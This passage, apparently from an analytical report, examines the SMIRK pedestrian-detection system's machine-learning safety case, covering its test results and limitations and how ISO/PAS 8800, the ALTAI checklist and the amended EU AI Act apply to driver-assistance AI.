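| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
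| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 45 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Man (construction worker) | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the most troublesome data slice and examine it in detail. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where they cover few pixels and the targets do not apply. Within 50 metres, the component missed only 0.81 per cent of children.

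The construction worker is the bigger problem. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the cage added, and all of those were within 50 metres. The scripts put each figure through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close-range images. That implies a miss rate above 8 per cent, over the 7 per cent limit that the component meets on average. The team also required the component to detect pedestrians whatever they look like. The paper does not discuss this result. A likely cause is that his work clothes differ from anything the three training figures wore. If so, the cage rejected an unfamiliar figure, as its designers intended, even though he was a pedestrian.

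### Tests of the whole system

For the driving tests, the team listed the factors that could vary, such as the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, speed and crossing angle, and the speed of the car. Dividing each into a few classes gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 324 for basic shapes. The team reduced these to 25 and 13 scenarios by pairwise testing, which aims for a small set in which every pair of values, such as "child" and "far away", occurs at least once. The team then ran a copy of each scenario with random changes of up to 10 per cent in all the numbers.

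The 25 scenarios cannot provide the complete pairwise coverage that the paper describes, because six appearances and five crossing angles make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car. In the scenarios with shapes, every object is moving, although the design also lists stationary ones. A stationary object in the lane, such as a traffic cone, is an obvious test for ghost braking.

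SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. The car had about a second to brake, which seems long enough for full braking to have slowed it more, and the paper does not explain why it didn't.

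The randomly varied copies also passed, and SMIRK never braked for a shape. Processing an image took at most 52 milliseconds, well within the 100 available at ten frames per second.

The construction worker appears in four of these scenarios and their four copies, and SMIRK braked in all eight runs. This is weak reassurance, because all eight would pass about half the time even if the cage had an independent 8 per cent chance of rejecting him in each run.

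### Objections to the safety case

The most obvious objection is that SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues reply that industry partners supplied half the funding and found the work relevant, and that the requirements should carry over to real cars, although data management and deployment would change more. They concede that all the simulated pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Earlier work by some of the team found that very similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in two simulators.

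The team counts the similarity of its simulated negative examples among its main lessons, and that similarity strengthens this objection. If the system rejects every cone and pyramid, that is weak evidence of how it would handle signs, shadows and animals on a real road.

The tiny ODD is easier to defend. The team chose ideal conditions so that it could finish a complete safety case, and even that case was large. SMIRK therefore shows the least work such a case can involve, but not how the work grows when the ODD includes rain, darkness or a second pedestrian.

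The safety case also covers only the learned component. RISE states in the project's repository that the team assumed the surrounding development met all of ISO 26262, and that RISE provides no safety assurance for external tools. This narrow scope keeps the focus on the problems that machine learning adds, but the detector and the autoencoder both rely on outside software libraries, whose use a manufacturer would have to justify. SMIRK is also written in Python, which the authors consider a poor choice for a real car.

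Some of the system tests are less independent than the image tests. The businessman, one of the three figures in the development data, appears in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios. Another nine use figures from the developers' internal test data, which leaves 12 with figures reserved for verification. The authors do not address this overlap. It weakens these tests as evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar people, though it doesn't affect the results on the verification images.

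A more general criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The SMIRK paper does not address this directly, but the team took some precautions by assigning verification to separate engineers, keeping a log of erroneous behaviour and publishing its evidence.

The five-frame target suggests the charge is partly right. The team recorded a pass against a looser limit than the one it had written, and peer reviewers did not correct it. Readers can find the discrepancy only because both figures are public, and few manufacturers would publish as much. Even SMIRK's partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which it accepts as a threat to the work's validity.

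### Reuse and criticism since 2025

Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, welcome SMIRK as an independent evaluation of their method, and say that AMLAS needs to be combined with standards for the wider system, such as SOTIF. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports a similar view from experts at a seminar in April 2024. They held that safety is a property of the system, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction. On that view, SMIRK's 93 per cent measures performance, and the safety argument has to connect that performance to injuries.

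The 2025 version of AMLAS emphasizes what happens after release more. In its sixth stage, developers record their assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and monitor whether these remain true. The authors cite a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that revealed a new hazard in use, because it could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. SMIRK's sixth stage consists mostly of tests before release, which may not reveal such problems.

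Other researchers have applied part of AMLAS to a more complex driving system. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025), Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case for the component of Baidu's open-source driving software that predicts where other road users will go. They used a version of AMLAS adapted for existing systems and completed stages 1, 2 and 6, with 16 artifacts, so they did not test the guidance on data, training and verification, where SMIRK's evidence is most detailed. They also lacked the driving data to analyse how later changes would affect the argument.

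Keeping a safety case up to date may be the greater practical difficulty, because each retraining of the model could invalidate parts of the case. Large safety cases can run to several hundred pages, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which proposes using language models to help review them.

New kinds of driving system also bring hazards that SMIRK's argument does not cover. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) study cars that take spoken or written instructions from passengers. They cite SMIRK as earlier work but argue that existing approaches do not deal with a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. Their patterns add claims that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Like SMIRK, their example runs only in a simulator.

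## What ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act add

When Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's safety case in 2022, they wrote that a solid safety argument would have to satisfy ISO 8800, a standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that ISO was still preparing. ISO published it in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800. The European Union published its AI Act the same year, which sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. SMIRK's team could not have followed either document, but its evidence is public, so anyone can compare it with them.

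### The AI safety lifecycle

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that ISO produces faster than a full standard and may later turn into one. No law requires car makers to follow ISO/PAS 8800. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) count 49 mandatory requirements in nine of the specification's 15 clauses. Each of these nine clauses ends with a list of work products, the documents a developer must produce as evidence.

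The specification covers systematic errors in AI elements, random faults in the hardware that runs them, and output insufficiencies. An output insufficiency is a wrong and dangerous result that comes from how developers specified or trained the model, without any bug in the software. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF with requirements specific to AI, especially on the quality of data. Its lifecycle runs roughly as follows:

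1. The engineers responsible for the surrounding vehicle system allocate safety requirements to the AI system, and its developers refine them.
2. The developers design the system and its components, and prepare the data.
3. They verify the trained component, then verify and validate the AI system as a whole. A safety analysis accompanies this work.
4. They evaluate the assurance argument, which corresponds to the safety case. If the AI system can't meet its requirements, they revise it or ask for extra measures elsewhere in the vehicle, such as a second sensor.
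5. After release, they monitor whether the requirements and the argument still hold, and return to the earlier steps if they don't.

Most of this is familiar from SMIRK's safety case, whose numerical targets, data requirements and independent tests closely match the clauses on requirements, data and verification. SMIRK is weaker on two other clauses. One covers operation and decommissioning, but SMIRK has almost no evidence for the period after release. The other covers confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop the model, and RISE expressly gives no safety assurance for external tools. Borg does not appear to have published an assessment of the finished specification, so it is unclear whether he sees the same gaps.

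Few companies seem to have got as far as such a comparison. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 practitioners and researchers and found that some knew the specification well, but their organisations mostly had no formal way of conforming to it. The interviewees described problems throughout the development process, and repeatedly complained that standards fit real projects poorly, which adds verification work and leads to shortcuts. The study is a small master's thesis carried out with IBM, and many organisations had had little more than a year to react to the specification.

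### Reaching an ASIL

ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how a learned component reaches a given ASIL, so a developer can produce every work product in the specification and still not know whether the trained model is good enough for ASIL B or ASIL D.

Two specialists at CARIAD, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, have proposed a way to close this gap. They add phases for data preparation, model training and deployment to the lifecycle. The output of each phase must show properties such as robustness, interpretability and sound handling of uncertainty. Developers test for these properties with methods that have a "rigor" value, an idea borrowed from IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262. More effective methods correspond to a higher ASIL. Development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept, and one developer there says it revealed "white spots" in the data selected for a model.

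The proposal gives teams definite steps to follow, which is an advantage over the current lack of guidance. But it keeps ISO 26262's assumption that more rigorous work leaves less risk. For a trained model, a rigorous test may only show that the model misses 3 per cent of pedestrians, and someone must still decide whether that is acceptable at ASIL D. The published evidence for the concept also consists of statements from colleagues in the same corporate group. A stronger test would be to have separate teams grade the same model and see whether they assign the same ASIL.

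### The assessment list for trustworthy AI

The European Union first approached AI through voluntary ethics guidelines. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society, who defined seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In 2020 the group turned them into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of checklists that organisations can use to assess their own systems.

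Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK in their 2021 study, while SMIRK was still under development. Two authors at Lund University drafted the answers. Two at RISE, including Borg, then refined the draft with them and added an ethical perspective, and four engineers from Infotiv checked it from an industrial perspective. Since SMIRK was a research prototype, the authors imagined how the fictional Company X would sell it to a car maker. They described four versions, from a minimal product trained only on simulated images to one that retrains itself in each car every night.

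| ALTAI requirement | Does it apply to a driver assistance system? |
| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Mostly, except questions about direct interaction and emotional attachment |
| Technical robustness and safety | Yes |
| Privacy and data governance | Yes |
| Transparency | Traceability and explanation do, communication with users does not |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias and consultation do, accessibility does not |
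| Societal and environmental well-being | No |
| Accountability | Yes, except one question about redress |

Many of the exclusions arise because a supplier cannot settle the question alone. For example, a driver deals with the car as a whole, and the manufacturer has to combine messages from dozens of subsystems into one display, so a supplier cannot decide alone how the driver learns that SMIRK is outside its ODD. That is a reason to assign the question to the manufacturer rather than drop it. The same goes for the questions on society and the environment. Borg and colleagues mark them all as not applicable, although they write more carefully in their abstract that a supplier cannot tackle them in isolation.

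Their main finding is that appropriate safety and security certification would be enough to satisfy ALTAI. This is convincing for robustness and safety, because the checklists there are broad and the car standards are much more detailed. It is less convincing for privacy and fairness. Company X's plan includes automatic blurring of faces, a data protection officer, separate certification for privacy management, fairness training for all staff and a toolkit for detecting bias. Certification to ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 would supply few of these.

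The version that retrains every night is also hard to fit into ordinary certification. It could learn from a missed pedestrian by comparing its output with the driver's braking, but for it to learn from ghost braking, the driver would have to report the error, perhaps by pressing a button. Company X would run its statistical tests both in the car and in the cloud. The study leaves open whether an assessor would accept a newly trained network every day on the basis of those tests.

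Borg and colleagues proposed three changes to ALTAI:

- The expert group should write variants for the concept, development and operation of a system, and make repeated assessment easier. The existing list often reads as if the product were finished.
- Ethicists and engineers should adapt the list to particular industries, much as IEC 61508 gave rise to separate standards for different sectors.
- The list needs reorganising. The section on robustness and safety is too large, the one on accountability repeats questions from elsewhere, and some items have no identifier.

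All eight authors had taken part in SMIRK workshops, and nobody outside the project checked their answers. The study is therefore better evidence about whether the questions are useful than about whether SMIRK is trustworthy.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

Unlike the voluntary ALTAI, the AI Act is binding. In *Navigating the upcoming European Union AI act* (2024), Wagner, Borg and Runeson gave software engineers an overview of the Act's main requirements, its high-risk classification and what matters for implementing it. The article came out in January 2024, six months before the final Act. The EU has since amended the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so engineers now need to work from the amended text.

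Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use, such as biometric identification, or because it is part of a regulated product. Article 6(1) covers the second case, which applies to cars. An AI system in a car is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Cars meet the assessment condition because an approval authority must approve each vehicle type.

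The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or performance, with no bearing on safety, do not qualify. This would exclude a network that picks music for the driver. SMIRK would qualify on both grounds, since it is meant to prevent collisions and could cause one by braking when nothing is there.

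Articles 8 to 15 of the Act contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### How those requirements reach cars

The AI Act's requirements for risk management, data and accuracy do not apply directly to car makers, even though SMIRK is described as high-risk. EU vehicle type approval is in Section B of Annex I. Under the amended Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products.

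Instead, the Act changes the laws under which the Commission makes vehicle rules. *Article 107*, as published by the European Commission, adds a paragraph to the type-approval regulation, (EU) 2018/858. Under it, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain delegated acts concerning AI safety components. *Article 109* does the same for implementing acts under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which deals with automated and fully automated vehicles. SMIRK only assists a driver, so *Article 107* is more relevant to it.

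"Taken into account" is weaker than "applied". The Commission could presumably copy Article 10 into a vehicle rule, adapt it, or conclude that an existing rule already achieves the same result. The recitals to the amendment are more definite. According to them, the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". But recitals explain a law without creating duties, and these give no date.

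The same amendment makes a firmer commitment for machinery than for cars. It moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must now write AI requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the Act's provisions on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. For cars, the amendment sets no such deadline, and Articles 107 and 109 mention only the technical requirements. The omission of monitoring after sale matters because this is one of SMIRK's weak points, although vehicle law could cover it separately.

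The instructions to the Commission in Articles 107 and 109 have applied since 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for products in Annex I, including the classification in Article 6(1), to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a manufacturer of a system like SMIRK therefore has no direct duty under the Act to meet Articles 9, 10 or 15, and the start of the postponed rules in 2028 will not by itself create one.

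Under the new Article 60a, EU countries may let manufacturers prepare by testing in real traffic whether a vehicle's AI conforms to Articles 8 to 15. The country must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and each manufacturer must agree on a test plan with the authorities.

Manufacturers would also benefit from harmonised standards, which spell out how to meet the Act. Those who follow them are legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Quality management is not among the requirements that the Commission must take into account for cars. ISO/PAS 8800 is not a harmonised standard, so manufacturers who follow it are not presumed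 to comply with the Act.

### SMIRK's evidence under Articles 9, 10 and 15

If a future vehicle rule copied the EU AI Act's articles on risk management, data governance and accuracy word for word, SMIRK's safety case would supply much of the evidence, with some clear gaps.

| Article | Evidence from SMIRK | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Hazard analysis, numerical targets, safety cage | A link from the targets to injuries, correct use of one limit, monitoring after release |
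| 10, data governance | 20 data requirements, separate data sets, formal inspection | Children in the training data, girls in any data, real images |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Results on 208,884 unseen images, simulated driving tests | Limits for each group of pedestrians, tests against attack, results from a real camera |

Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. SMIRK has these, but with the safety cage the component missed the five-frame target, and the team still recorded a pass. Under Article 9, the provider would have to improve the component, or justify a new limit and repeat the risk analysis.

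Under the article, providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. SMIRK's separate results for children would be useful evidence, though they come from a single simulated boy.

Article 10 requires data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. SMIRK's four headings, relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, are nearly the same. Because completeness depends on the intended purpose and SMIRK's ODD includes only upright pedestrians, data without wheelchair users could count as complete. An assessor who objected would have to argue under Article 9 that a wheelchair user on a rural road is a foreseeable risk.

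To check whether a detector is biased, for example by missing people with disabilities or from ethnic minorities more often, a manufacturer may need sensitive personal data about the real people in its images. The new Article 4a permits the use of such data under strict conditions, including that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. But Article 4a is not among the provisions that apply to Section B products. If a vehicle rule took over the duty to check for bias, it seems the permission would have to come from elsewhere.

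Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use. A manufacturer would probably declare SMIRK's overall figures, which look good but don't show the weaker close-range results for the construction worker. A limit for each group would be more informative than one average, and the test data to calculate it already exist.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) gives a more detailed list of checks. It divides the Act's requirements into 11 groups, seven taken from the principles behind ALTAI, and assigns checks to each. A check is either a control, such as confirming that a procedure exists, or a test of how the system behaves. For robustness, the list includes stress tests, simulated attacks, a way to hand control to a human, and a test of whether the model's confidence matches its performance.

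SMIRK does well on the handover, because the driver stays in control whenever the cage rejects a detection. It does less well on drift detection, which means noticing when conditions in use have moved away from those in the training data. The cage checks each image separately, so it could reject more and more pedestrians as fashions change over several years without anyone at the supplier noticing. SMIRK's published verification and driving tests also include no deliberate attacks. Buscemi and colleagues' list gives a car maker more guidance than the text of Article 15, though they do not present it as exhaustive and wrote it mainly for systems that are high-risk because of their use.

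### Producing the evidence automatically

Much of this evidence is no longer valid once the model changes. Wagner (2024) argues in *Continuous quality assurance and ML pipelines under the AI Act* that automated pipelines are likely to become a deciding factor in whether machine learning systems comply with the law. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of programs that prepares the data, trains the model and tests it whenever something changes. If it also records each step, developers get up-to-date evidence with every new version. Wagner began with a literature review and interviews, and planned to develop tools later, possibly in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision.

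For cars, the sandbox part of the plan depends on future vehicle rules, because Article 2(2) opens the Act's sandboxes to Section B products only to the extent that the laws covering those products include the Act's high-risk requirements. Until vehicle law includes them, road tests under Article 60a are the more realistic option in countries that allow them.

If SMIRK's 1 per cent limit had been stored as a number next to the five-frame test, a pipeline would have reported a failure, regardless of what the engineers remembered about the target. It could just as easily have reported the construction worker's miss rate if someone had asked for results by figure. But no pipeline could have worked out that 93 per cent was the right target, since that depends on how many injuries people are prepared to accept.

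The practitioners whom Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed would probably agree with this division of labour. They were open to using AI tools to prepare safety evidence but insisted on keeping a human in the process, mainly because someone has to be accountable for the result. Many car companies already avoid full automation for similar reasons. Their pipelines keep each new software version ready for release, and a person decides whether it goes into the cars.
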